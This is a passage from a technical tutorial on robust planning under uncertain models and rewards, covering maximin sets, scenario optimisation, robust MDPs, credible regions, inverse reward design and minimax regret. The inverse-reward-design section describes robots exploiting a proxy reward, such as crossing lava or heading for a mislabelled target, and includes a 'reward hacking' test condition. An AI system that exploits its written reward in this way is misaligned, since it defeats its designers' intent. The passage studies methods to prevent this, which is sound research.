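| From 0.6 to below 0.9 | θ1, θ2 | B | 6 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 or above | θ1, θ2, θ3 | C | 1 | 1.9 |

Raising β moves from MAP planning to planning for the full worst case. The lowest value falls steadily as the set grows, but the average is highest at the middle setting. Cohen and Hutter mention a reason not to use the highest β. In 2003, Gaskett found in experiments that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. That form of pessimism guards against bad luck within a model as well as against a wrong model.

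The β rule depends on how the planner divides its hypotheses. Suppose the planner replaces θ1 with ten almost identical versions, each with probability 0.06. The most probable models are now θ2 at 0.3 and θ3 at 0.1. With β = 0.35, the set goes from θ1 alone to θ2 and θ3, and the chosen plan switches from A to C, although the planner's beliefs have hardly changed. Ranking the values of a continuous parameter by density causes a similar problem, because rescaling the parameter changes the ranking.

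The planner can also draw a finite number of models at random from the posterior and guard against the worst of them. This is convenient when an algorithm can sample from the posterior but can't describe its shape. The number of draws determines how cautious the plan is, even if the planner never explicitly sets a level of caution.

### What the worst-case value guarantees

If the set is likely to contain the true model, a plan's worst-case value is a lower bound that is likely to hold. Suppose the set satisfies

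Pr(θ ∈ Θ | D) ≥ 1 − δ,

and write L(π) for the minimum of J(π, θ) over Θ. If the true model is in Θ, then J(π, θ) can't be lower than L(π), because L(π) is the minimum over a set that includes the true model. The event "θ is in Θ" therefore lies inside the event "J(π, θ) ≥ L(π)", so the second event is at least as probable as the first:

Pr(J(π, θ) ≥ L(π) | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

Simeone proves this for a single decision that depends on a hidden state. In the table, {θ1, θ2} has probability 0.9, so plan B is worth at least 6 with probability at least 0.9.

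If the true model is in the set, the bounds for all plans hold at once, so the planner can choose the plan with the highest L(π) without invalidating its bound, which avoids the optimizer's curse.

The guarantee doesn't make the plan good. Plan C is worth at least 1 under every model in the table, but if θ1 is true, it earns 8 less than plan A. A plan worth 1.1 under all three models would replace C because its guarantee is better, even though it would earn less than C under both of the more probable models.

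This method also gives no protection against models outside the set. With β = 0.75, the planner chooses B, which is worth at least 6 with probability 0.9. If B were worth −50 instead of −5 under the excluded model θ3, the bound and the choice would stay the same, but B's average would fall to 1.6, below the averages of both other plans. L(π) bounds the expected total reward, so a single run can earn less than L(π) even when the true model is in the set.

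Several sets can have the required probability, and some give higher bounds than others. Suppose the probabilities of θ1, θ2 and θ3 were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the planner wanted a set with a probability of at least 0.7. Adding the most probable models first gives {θ1, θ3}, which leads to plan C and a bound of 1. The set {θ1, θ2} also qualifies and leads to plan B and a bound of 6.

Simeone proves that if the planner picks the set that gives the highest bound, the maximin plan also has the highest value at risk, which is the largest value a plan reaches with probability at least 1 − δ. But the planner gets that bound by leaving out the models in which the plan does worst, so plan B still has a 0.3 probability of being worth −5.

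### Sample size as a hidden dial

Suppose the planner draws N models independently from the posterior in the table and plans for the worst of them. The probability that θ3 appears at least once is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 41% for five draws, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. If θ3 appears, the planner chooses C. If it doesn't, the planner chooses B when at least one draw is θ2, and A when every draw is θ1. The probability of each choice is:

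| Number of draws | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| 10 | 1% | 34% | 65% |
| 30 | 0% | 4% | 96% |

A plan's minimum value across the sampled models can only fall or stay the same as the planner adds draws, so a larger sample makes the planner more cautious. An average instead settles near the true posterior average. Two planners with the same posterior and rule can therefore choose different plans because one had more computing time or because their random draws differed.

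For a single plan and a continuous posterior, the lowest of N sampled values has, on average, 1/(N + 1) of the posterior below it. On average, then, 10% of the posterior lies below the lowest of nine draws, and 1% lies below the lowest of 99. A planner who reports only "the worst of the sampled models" omits N, which largely determines how cautious the plan is.

### What scenario optimisation proves

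The lower-bound guarantee doesn't apply directly to a sample from a continuous posterior. Any finite set of models has a total probability of zero, so the sample almost certainly misses the true model. Scenario optimisation, a method from robust optimisation and control, instead bounds the probability that a new model would be worse for the chosen plan than every model in the sample.

Suppose a plan consists of d adjustable numbers x, and J(x, θ) is concave in x, so that blending two plans is worth at least the same blend of their values. The planner draws N models and solves:

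maximise v, subject to J(x, θᵢ) ≥ v for i = 1, …, N.

Each of the N sampled models adds one constraint. The d plan variables and the level v make n = d + 1 unknowns. Let x* and v* be the solution, and let V be the posterior probability of the models under which J(x*, θ) < v*. V depends on which models the planner drew, and its average over possible samples is at most n/(N + 1).

To see why, suppose the planner draws N + 1 models, sets one aside at random, and solves the problem with the other N. The model set aside breaks the constraint only if including it would have changed the solution. In a convex problem with n unknowns and a unique solution, at most n constraints can have this effect, much as two lines are enough to fix a corner in a plane. Each model is equally likely to be set aside, so the probability of a violation is at most n/(N + 1).

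In 2008, Campi and Garatti proved a sharper result, which limits the chance of an unlucky sample:

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), with the sum from i = 0 to n − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. For some convex problems the two sides are equal, so no general bound of this kind can be tighter.

The formula gives the number of models to draw. Suppose the planner wants a 95% chance, over random draws of the sample, that the plan's value falls below v* in models that hold at most 10% of the posterior probability. If the plan is fixed and only v is unknown, 29 draws are enough. If the plan has one adjustable number, the planner needs 46. The extra draws compensate for choosing a plan that suits the sample.

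The result holds for a posterior of any shape. The planner can also use recorded cases instead of draws from a model, if the cases are independent observations from the distribution of interest. If the sampled worst case leads to an overly cautious plan, the planner can discard some of the worst models and solve the problem again. This raises v* but weakens the guarantee, which the planner must recalculate to account for the discarded models. As with the earlier bound, the guarantee does not limit how far below v* the plan's value may fall.

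Choosing one plan from a list is not a convex problem, but a simpler argument works when the list is short. For any single plan, the probability that more than a share ε of the posterior lies below its lowest sampled value is at most (1 − ε)^N. With M plans, the probability that this happens to at least one is at most M(1 − ε)^N. For three plans, 39 draws are enough to be 95% confident that none has more than 10% of the posterior below its lowest sampled value, the same levels as before. Policies for MDPs are harder to handle because a policy's value is usually not concave in its parameters and the number of possible policies can be enormous. Researchers are still working on guarantees for such non-convex problems.

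## Uncertain dynamics: taking the worst case step by step

Most MDPs have too many policies to search them all for the one with the best worst case. An MDP with 50 states and five actions has more than 10³⁴ policies that assign one action to each state. When the transition probabilities are known, a planner avoids this search by computing values one step at a time. In 2005, Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, extended this method to uncertain transition probabilities.

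Their model is the robust MDP. It has the usual states, actions and rewards, but each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible transition probabilities instead of a single list. The planner solves the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over p ∈ P(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) },

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The value v(s) is the highest expected total reward that the planner can guarantee from state s. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compare the problem to a game in which the planner picks the actions and an opponent picks the worst transition probabilities from the sets.

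### One backup by hand

A backup computes the right-hand side of the equation for one state, using the current estimates of the next states' values. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the state offers two actions. Action 1 gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with value 20 with probability p, and otherwise to a state with value 10. The data are consistent with any p between 0.5 and 0.8. Action 2 gives an immediate reward of 1 and always leads to a state with value 15.

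- Action 1 with p = 0.5: 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10) = 13.5
- Action 1 with p = 0.8: 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10) = 16.2
- Action 2: 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5

The robust planner values action 1 at 13.5 and action 2 at 14.5, so it chooses action 2 and records 14.5 as the state's new value. A planner that used the midpoint of the interval, 0.65, would value action 1 at 14.85 and choose it.

The value is linear in p, so the worst p is always at one end of the interval. Which end depends on the values of the next states. If later backups made the first state worth less than the second, the worst case would be p = 0.8.

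The planner repeats the backups for every state until the values settle. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after 44 rounds.

### Why rectangularity makes the backup valid

The maximin rule takes one minimum over complete models, while the robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. They give the same result if the set of models is rectangular, which means that any transition probabilities allowed for one state and action can occur together with any allowed for another.

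This is because, for a fixed policy, rectangularity ensures that the worst transition probabilities for every state and action together form a complete model in the set. The policy's value in that model is its robust value. No other model in the set can give a lower value, because switching to other allowed probabilities cannot lower the result of a backup.

Without rectangularity, the worst cases for different states may come from different models, and there may be no plausible model that contains them all. The step-by-step calculation then gives a lower bound, which can be far below the true worst case.

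Finding the exact maximin policy for an arbitrary set is NP-hard. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) credits this result to Nilim and El Ghaoui and to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

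### The price of rectangularity

Suppose a planner passes through two states and the same coin is tossed once in each. The planner gets a reward of 1 for heads in state 1 and for tails in state 2. The coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the planner doesn't know which.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Heads probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
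| Separate worst case in each state | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The expected total is 1 under both models, so uncertainty about the coin doesn't matter. But a rectangular set also contains a model in which the probability of heads is 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. The robust planner therefore values the two bets at 0.4 and would give them up for a sure payment of 0.5.

Researchers have proposed several less conservative sets. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem also studied s-rectangular sets, which have one worst case per state, shared by all the actions there. Suppose that exactly one of two roads is blocked and that taking the open road gives a reward of 1. If the planner takes a separate worst case for each action, both roads are worth 0. With one worst case per state, a planner who picks a road at random guarantees an average reward of 0.5. S-rectangular sets don't help with the coin example, because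 the coin links two different states.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe two approaches that account for links between states. One models the correlations between uncertain transition probabilities. The other limits how many times these probabilities can deviate from their means. Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a limit of this kind in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012). If the coin's mean probability of heads is 0.5 and only one of the two states may deviate from it, the worst total is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. To use such a limit, the planner has to decide how many deviations are plausible.

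### From a posterior to a set of transition probabilities

Petrik and Russell build the sets from credible regions. For S states, A actions and a permitted failure probability δ, the steps are:

1. Draw many models from the posterior. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 draws for each state and action.
2. For each state and action, average the drawn transition probabilities to get a central list p̄.
3. Measure how far each draw is from p̄ by adding up the absolute differences (the L1 distance, which is at most 2).
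4. Sort the distances and choose the smallest radius that leaves less than a share δ/(SA) of the draws outside.
5. Include every list of transition probabilities within that radius of p̄.
6. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.

Each of the SA sets excludes the true transition probabilities with probability at most δ/(SA), so the probability that at least one does is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the sets contain the true probabilities, and the robust value is a lower bound on the true value for every policy at once.

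Dividing δ among the sets makes each one large. With 50 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, each set must contain 99.98% of the posterior for its state and action. On average, only one draw in 5,000 falls outside such a set, so 1,000 draws are too few to locate its edge.

The usual alternative is a distribution-free set, which needs no prior. It is centred on the observed frequencies, and Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, gives the radius

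√( (2/n) × ln( SA × 2^S / δ ) ),

where n is the number of recorded transitions for that state and action.

Petrik and Russell give an example with three possible next states, which appear three, two and five times in ten recorded transitions. At 90% confidence for a single state and action, the distribution-free set has a radius of about 0.94, while the credible region under a uniform prior has a radius of about 0.5. The distribution-free set would need about 35 transitions to become that small.

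The gap tends to widen as the number of states grows, because the formula accounts for 2^S possible groups of next states. With 50 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, a distribution-free radius of 0.5 requires about 345 recorded transitions for each of the 250 state-action pairs.

Even credible regions were more cautious than necessary. In a test with one action and five next states, Petrik and Russell allowed the lower bound to exceed the true value 5% of the time, but it never did with either kind of set across 200 simulated datasets of each size.

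### Fitting the set to the values that matter

A credible region is often larger than necessary. It gives a valid bound for every possible assignment of values to the next states, but the planner needs a bound only for the values in its own solution.

Behzadian et al. and Lobo et al. use the same example. One action leads to one of three end states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), so the bad state has a mean probability of about 0.05. The goal is a return that the planner can guarantee with 80% confidence.

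From 100 posterior draws, Lobo and colleagues obtained a credible region with a radius of 0.277. The worst case in this region moves half of that, about 0.14, from the good states to the bad one, so the guaranteed return is 0.025. But the return is 0.25 − 1.25q, where q is the probability of the bad state. The posterior for q is Beta(1, 20), so q is below about 0.077 with probability 0.8, and the planner could guarantee about 0.153. (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17, which is slightly too high.) The credible region is larger than necessary because it also covers shifts between the two good states, which don't affect the return.

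Lobo and colleagues prove that this excess grows with the number of states, S. They compare credible regions with the smaller sets implied by a method that takes a low percentile of the value at each step. When there is enough data for the posterior to be roughly normal, a credible region extends further than the smaller set in at least one direction, by a factor that grows roughly as √S. At 95% confidence for each set, their formula gives a factor of about 1.9 for five states and 5 for 50.

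Petrik and Russell had already proposed RSVF, which fits the sets to the planner's own values. For those values, a set only needs to contain one list of transition probabilities whose expected next value is no higher than under the true probabilities. RSVF builds small sets that meet this condition with the required probability, solves the robust MDP and checks whether the condition still holds for the new values. If it doesn't, RSVF adds the new values to its list and rebuilds the sets. This loop may never end, so the planner may have to use credible regions instead for some states and actions.

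In the test with five next states, RSVF's bound failed 5% of the time, as intended. In an earlier short paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) found that RSVF's bounds were almost twice as tight as those from credible regions in a model of an invasive species. But the bounds never failed there, so the method was still too cautious. Russel and Petrik attributed this to the division of δ among many sets, the approximate construction of each set, and rectangularity.

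Behzadian and colleagues keep the credible region but change its shape. They first solve the average model to estimate the value of each next state. They then give more weight to errors in the probabilities of states whose values are far from the middle, which makes the region narrower in the directions that affect the return most. They then recompute the radius so that the region still holds the required share of the posterior.

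The table compares the sets on five problems with δ = 0.05. It shows how far the guaranteed return fell below the best return in the average model, divided by the size of that best return. Lower values are better. All the sets in the table use the L1 distance.

| Problem | Distribution-free | Credible region | Reshaped credible region |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Machine replacement | 5.83 | 1.56 | 0.41 |
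| Population control | 5.66 | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Inventory | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Pole balancing | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

A posterior alone helped greatly in machine replacement but hardly at all in pole balancing, where nearly all the improvement came from reshaping. The guarantee for inventory management was weak with every set.

These figures measure the guarantees, and a policy can do better than its guarantee. Lobo and colleagues tested the policies on posterior models not used in planning, and recorded the return that each policy exceeded in 95% of them. In a pest-control problem with 50 states, that return was about −9,130 for distribution-free sets, −6,010 for credible regions and −5,410 for reshaped ones. Their own method, which doesn't build sets, reached about −4,580. In river swimming, it scored 68.5, barely above the 67.3 for ordinary credible regions.

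### When a plan survives new data

A plan is dynamically consistent if the planner still prefers it after seeing new data. Planning for the posterior average produces such plans when the planner updates by Bayes' rule. The average value of a plan is a weighted sum of its average values after each possible observation, so the best plan contains the best response to each observation.

The maximin rule can lack this property when the set isn't rectangular. In the coin example, suppose the planner can choose, after the toss in state 1, between the bet on tails in state 2 and a sure payment of 0.3. Before the first toss, a plan to bet is worth 1 under both models, while a plan to take the payment is worth only 0.5 if the probability of heads is 0.2. Plans that depend on the first toss guarantee at most 0.9, so the maximin planner intends to bet.

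One toss can't rule out either model. After it, the bet on tails is worth 0.2 in the worst case, so the planner takes the payment of 0.3 instead. The preference changes because the bet on heads, which hedged the bet on tails, is now over. If the planner could commit to its original plan, it would keep the guarantee of 1. By switching to the payment, it follows a policy that guaranteed only 0.5 at the start.

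An averaging planner that starts with equal probabilities for the two models would value the bet on tails at 0.32 after heads and 0.68 after tails, so it would bet in both cases, as planned.

A rectangular set removes the inconsistency because the planner ignores the hedge from the start. It values the two bets at 0.4 and the plan with the sure payment at 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it chooses the payment before the first toss and still prefers it afterwards.

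This consistency holds only while the sets stay the same. If new data rule out some models, a planner that updates its sets may prefer a different plan. In the table of three plans and three models, a maximin planner that considers every model chooses plan C, but switches to plan B once the data rule out θ3.

### Sets that shrink during a mission

*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) uses this kind of updating in simulated surveillance flights. An uncrewed aircraft moves around a network of locations and gathers information at each one. The possible types of threat are known, but not which type is at each location. The threat type affects how much information the aircraft gathers and how likely the threat is to detect it.

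At first, the planner treats every threat type as possible at every location. After each observation, it updates the probabilities for that location by Bayes' rule and removes any type whose probability falls below a threshold. If the probability of the most likely type exceeds a second, higher threshold, the planner keeps only that type. It never restores a removed type. At regular intervals, it solves the robust Bellman equation again with the remaining types.

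The first experiment used 12 locations, three threat types and four ways of sensing. Choi and Li compared the method with a planner that always assumed the most probable threat type at each location and a robust planner whose sets never shrank. The averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps were:

| Planner | Reward from observations | Detections | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking sets | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
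| Most probable type | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Fixed sets | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The planner with fixed sets always sensed in the way that was safest when the threat type was unknown. But each threat type had a better way of sensing, which gave more information at less risk. The planner with shrinking sets learned to use it, so it gathered more information and was detected less often. Its sets shrank quickly over about the first 500 steps. Because it had fewer threat types to check, it also needed only 32 milliseconds of computing time per step, compared with 47 for the planner with fixed sets.

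The planner that assumed the most probable type gathered the most information, but its total was low because detection carried a heavy penalty. The planners could rank differently under a smaller penalty.

In a second experiment, with different penalties and threat types that were harder to tell apart, the average totals were 4,417 for shrinking sets, −154 for the most probable type and −1,998 for fixed sets. Results varied widely between runs. In a third experiment, on networks of up to 40 locations, shrinking sets again had the highest average total on every network.

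In all three experiments, the threat type affected only the rewards, not the aircraft's movements. The results therefore support shrinking the sets but don't test the method on uncertain transition probabilities. The planner's initial list also always included the true threat type.

Choi and Li prove that the robust value remains a lower bound on the policy's true value as long as the true threat type has not been ruled out at any location. This condition becomes harder to meet as the number of locations grows. If the planner kept a single type at each of 12 locations with 95% confidence, and the errors were independent, the probability that all 12 were correct would be 54%.

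## Uncertain goals: what the worst case is measured against

When only the transition probabilities are uncertain, every model shares one reward function, so a value of 5 means the same thing under all of them. When the reward function is uncertain, the standard for scoring plans differs between models, so a worst-case planner compares values that may not share a zero point. The choice of zero point for each model can then change which plan the planner picks.

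### The written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works on terrain with only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it maximises the reward as written, it may drive straight through the lava, because the reward doesn't penalise it.

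Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward, which they call the proxy, as evidence about the reward Alice intended. She chose the proxy because it led to good behaviour in the training environment. Other reward functions that would have led to the same behaviour there are just as plausible, including some that heavily penalise lava. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the task of inferring the intended reward from the proxy and the training environment.

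The rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. A trajectory ξ, the path the robot takes, has features φ(ξ) and earns w · φ(ξ) under weights w. Let w̃ be the proxy weights, w* the intended weights and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average features of the trajectories that the robot would take in M̃ if it planned with w̃. The observation model is

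P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

Alice is therefore more likely to write a proxy if the resulting training behaviour earns a high reward under her intended weights. If β is 0, she is equally likely to write any proxy. As β grows, she becomes more and more likely to write the best one. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)] P(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

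Suppose the training map has a dirt route of six steps and a grass route of three, and each dirt step has a reward of −1. Alice intends each grass step to have a reward of either −3 or −1, and each lava step a reward of either −20 or +20. All four combinations have the same prior probability. She can write one of two proxies, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt.

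If grass has a reward of −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −9, so with β = 1 Alice would write this proxy with probability 0.95. If grass has a reward of −1, the grass route is worth −3 and the probability falls to 0.05. The posterior probability that the grass reward is −3 is therefore 0.95. Neither training route contains lava, so lava rewards of −20 and +20 each keep a probability of 0.5.

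Z(w) is hard to compute because it requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One sums the exponential over a random sample of proxies. The other uses a formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which amounts to treating the proxy's training behaviour as β expert demonstrations and inferring the reward from them.

### One minimum per route or one per step

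A planner that maximises the posterior average ignores the uncertainty about lava. Because value is linear in the weights, it plans with the mean lava reward, which is 0 in the example. Suppose a test map has a short route with two dirt steps and one lava step, and a detour with eight dirt steps. The short route is worth −22 or 18, for an average of −2, while the detour is worth −8. The averaging planner crosses the lava because −2 is better than −8, while the maximin planner takes the detour because the short route could be worth −22.

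*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows the same contrast with a tile of unknown reward. When the program planned with the mean reward, crossing the tile had a value of 8.0 and going around had a value of 5.2, so the program crossed. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing fell to 2.7, so the program went around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and plan against the worst of them. They consider two versions of the rule. The trajectory-wide version takes one minimum for the whole route:

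maximise over ξ: min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ).

The per-step version takes a separate minimum in each state sₜ along the route:

maximise over ξ: Σₜ min over i of wᵢ · φ(sₜ).

Suppose a route crosses one step of sand and one of ice. One sampled reward function assigns −5 to sand and +5 to ice, and another does the reverse. The route is worth 0 under both, so its trajectory-wide minimum is 0. Its per-step minimum is −10, which is lower than its value under either function because it combines the sand reward from the first with the ice reward from the second. A rectangular set of transition probabilities adds pessimism in the same way, since its worst case can also combine parts of different models.

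The per-step rule is easier to compute, because it produces an ordinary MDP in which each state's reward is its lowest sampled reward. Under the trajectory-wide rule, the worst weights depend on the whole route, so the planner can't assign a fixed reward to each state and needs a different method, such as linear programming.

The per-step rule also did substantially better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because they had only samples from an approximate posterior. Under the per-step rule, one sample can show that lava is bad and another that ice is bad, whereas the trajectory-wide rule needs a single sample that contains the worst case for every terrain.

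For example, suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each is harmful in 10% of the posterior, independently of the others. With 50 samples, the per-step rule counts all three as harmful with probability 98%. The trajectory-wide rule does so only if at least one sample has all three harmful, which has a probability of about 5%. With enough samples, both rules would count all three as harmful. The per-step rule's pessimism makes up for a small sample here, but in the sand-and-ice example it is an error.

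### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Some robots maximised the proxy as written, while others used IRD and planned for the worst sampled reward. The experiment had four conditions:

- Side effects: the robot has a separate feature for each terrain type, including lava, but lava never occurs in training.
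- Reward hacking: two sensors agree about every terrain in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- Raw observations: the robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, which depend on the terrain in a noisy way. The designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells.
- Classifier features: the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns rewards to the labels.

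Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They report these shares in bar charts without printed values, so the ranking is more reliable than any figure read off the bars. With separate terrain features, robots using IRD touched lava less often than robots that followed the proxy, in both the side-effects and the reward-hacking conditions. The pattern was similar with raw observations.

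All methods did much worse with classifier features. The classifier has to give lava one of its three labels. If it labels even one lava cell as a target, a robot that follows the proxy may head for that cell. IRD was also worse at inferring which rewards were uncertain, because the classifier had already turned the observations into labels.

The experiment shows that IRD can make a robot avoid terrain that its designer forgot, but it doesn't measure how much this caution interferes with the robot's task. A robot that never moved would have touched no lava and received a perfect score. Lava was also the only new terrain, so avoiding anything unfamiliar was always right.

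Another practical problem is that IRD has to plan with many sampled rewards while the robot is operating. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues avoid this in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021). They infer a posterior from human demonstrations, then use the uncertainty about each terrain's weight to choose a single cautious set of weights at the end of training. In a 3D simulation, their ground robot completely avoided dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios and took less risk than related methods in all three.

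### Why worst-case reward needs a reference point

Adding the same constant to every plan's value under a reward function doesn't change which plan is best. The zero point of an inferred reward is therefore usually arbitrary, and the evidence can't determine it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the training features by a constant vector φ₀ leaves the IRD posterior unchanged. The shift adds w · φ₀ to every trajectory's value, which depends on the weights w but not on the trajectory.

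An averaging planner can ignore such shifts, because they change every plan's average by the same amount. A maximin planner can't. In the table of three plans and three models, suppose each θ is a different reward function, and the planner subtracts one plan's value under each model from the values of all the plans. The lowest values become:

| Plan subtracted | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan chosen |
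|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | −5 | 1 | C |
| Plan A | 0 | −2 | −8 | A |
| Plan B | −25 | 0 | −6 | B |
| Plan C | −31 | −6 | 0 | C |

The maximin rule picks the plan whose scores the planner subtracted, whichever plan that is. That plan now scores 0 under every model, so another plan can beat it only by scoring above 0 under all three models, and no plan in the table does.

Choosing a zero point therefore means choosing a default plan that the robot will leave only for a sure improvement. This problem arises only when the rewards are uncertain. If the table showed profits in dollars under three models of the weather, zero would mean the same thing in each column, and subtracting plan A's profits would change the worst case from a measure of how much money a plan could lose to a measure of how much worse than A it could do.

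Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three reference points for the robot:

- The initial state: the planner sets the reward of the starting position to zero under every sampled reward function. When the rewards elsewhere are very uncertain, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- The training behaviour: the planner subtracts the reward for φ̃, the average features that the proxy produced in training. The robot then tries to reproduce those features in the new environment.
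- All available trajectories: for each set of weights, the planner subtracts c(w) = log ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ. This is a soft maximum, which the best trajectories dominate, so the robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every reward function.

The training behaviour worked best in their preliminary comparison. They suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a similar route despite the lava. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. In a building with no dirt or grass, for instance, the training features would be little help in deciding where the robot should go.

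### Minimax regret

Regret uses a different reference point for each model, namely the value of the best plan for that model:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ).

Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, the regrets are:

| | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 4 | 31 | 31 |
| Plan B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
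| Plan C | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The planner chooses B, while the maximin rule over the same three models chooses C. Adding a constant to every value in a column does not change the regrets, so the planner no longer has to choose a zero point. Subtracting the soft maximum of the three plans gives nearly the same result, with largest shortfalls of about 31.0, 6.0 and 8.1.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to MDPs with uncertain rewards and traces the rule to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ and the true reward is in the set, no other policy could have earned more than δ extra. This guarantee is relative to other policies, so the chosen policy may still earn very little.

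The difference between a relative and an absolute guarantee matters when one model is bad for every plan. Suppose a fourth model makes A, B and C all worth −40. All three plans then have the same lowest value, so the maximin rule doesn't distinguish between them. Each plan has zero regret under the new model, so minimax regret still selects B.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to train policies. In its example, a mouse learns to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only a tiny share of the training mazes, a policy that always goes to the corner has nearly the best possible average score, so ordinary training may produce it. Training for minimax regret favours mazes where the policy does much worse than it could, so it uses more mazes with the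 cheese outside the corner until the policy learns to go to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best average return on every mix of mazes from the allowed set. The policy can see which maze it is in, so zero regret in every maze is possible, which was not the case in the table. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. The method also needs a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes, and Alice's robot has no such signal when it reaches the lava.

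Minimax regret also has weaknesses. It ignores the probabilities of the models in the set, as the maximin rule does, and its choice can depend on plans that the planner would never choose. Suppose a plan D is worth −20 under θ1 and θ2 but 5 under θ3. Its largest regret is 30, so the planner rejects it. But D raises the best value under θ3 from 1 to 5, which raises B's largest regret from 6 to 10. C's largest regret stays at 8, so the planner switches from B to C. Adding D doesn't change the choice between A, B and C under the maximin rule or the posterior average.

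Regret also depends on the scale of each reward function. Multiplying all the rewards in θ1 by 20 leaves the best plan for θ1 unchanged, but the plans' largest regrets become 31, 40 and 160, so the planner chooses A. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) limits the scale by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The posterior average depends on scale too, because a model with larger rewards has more influence on it.

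Computing minimax regret is harder than computing a worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier point out that a step-by-step calculation would let an opponent choose a different reward function at each step, which makes the opponent too powerful. Their method keeps a short list of reward functions and extends it as needed. With only θ1 on the list, the planner chooses A. It then searches for the reward function that gives A the most regret, finds θ3 and adds it. With θ1 and θ3 on the list, the planner chooses B, whose largest regret is 6. No reward function outside the list gives B more regret, so the search ends.

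In an MDP, finding the worst reward function for a policy requires a slow search over integer variables, and the exact method was practical only for small problems. A faster approximation gave regrets with an average error well under 10%.

### Average regret and average value

Minimising the average regret over the posterior gives the same plan as maximising the average value. If J*(θ) is the value of the best plan for θ, then

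E[J*(θ) − J(π, θ)] = E[J*(θ)] − E[J(π, θ)].

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. In the table it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.9. Subtracting each plan's average value from 7.9 gives average regrets of 4.3, 1.8 and 6.0 for A, B and C. Measuring against the best plan changes the choice only when the planner ranks plans by something other than the average, such as the maximum.

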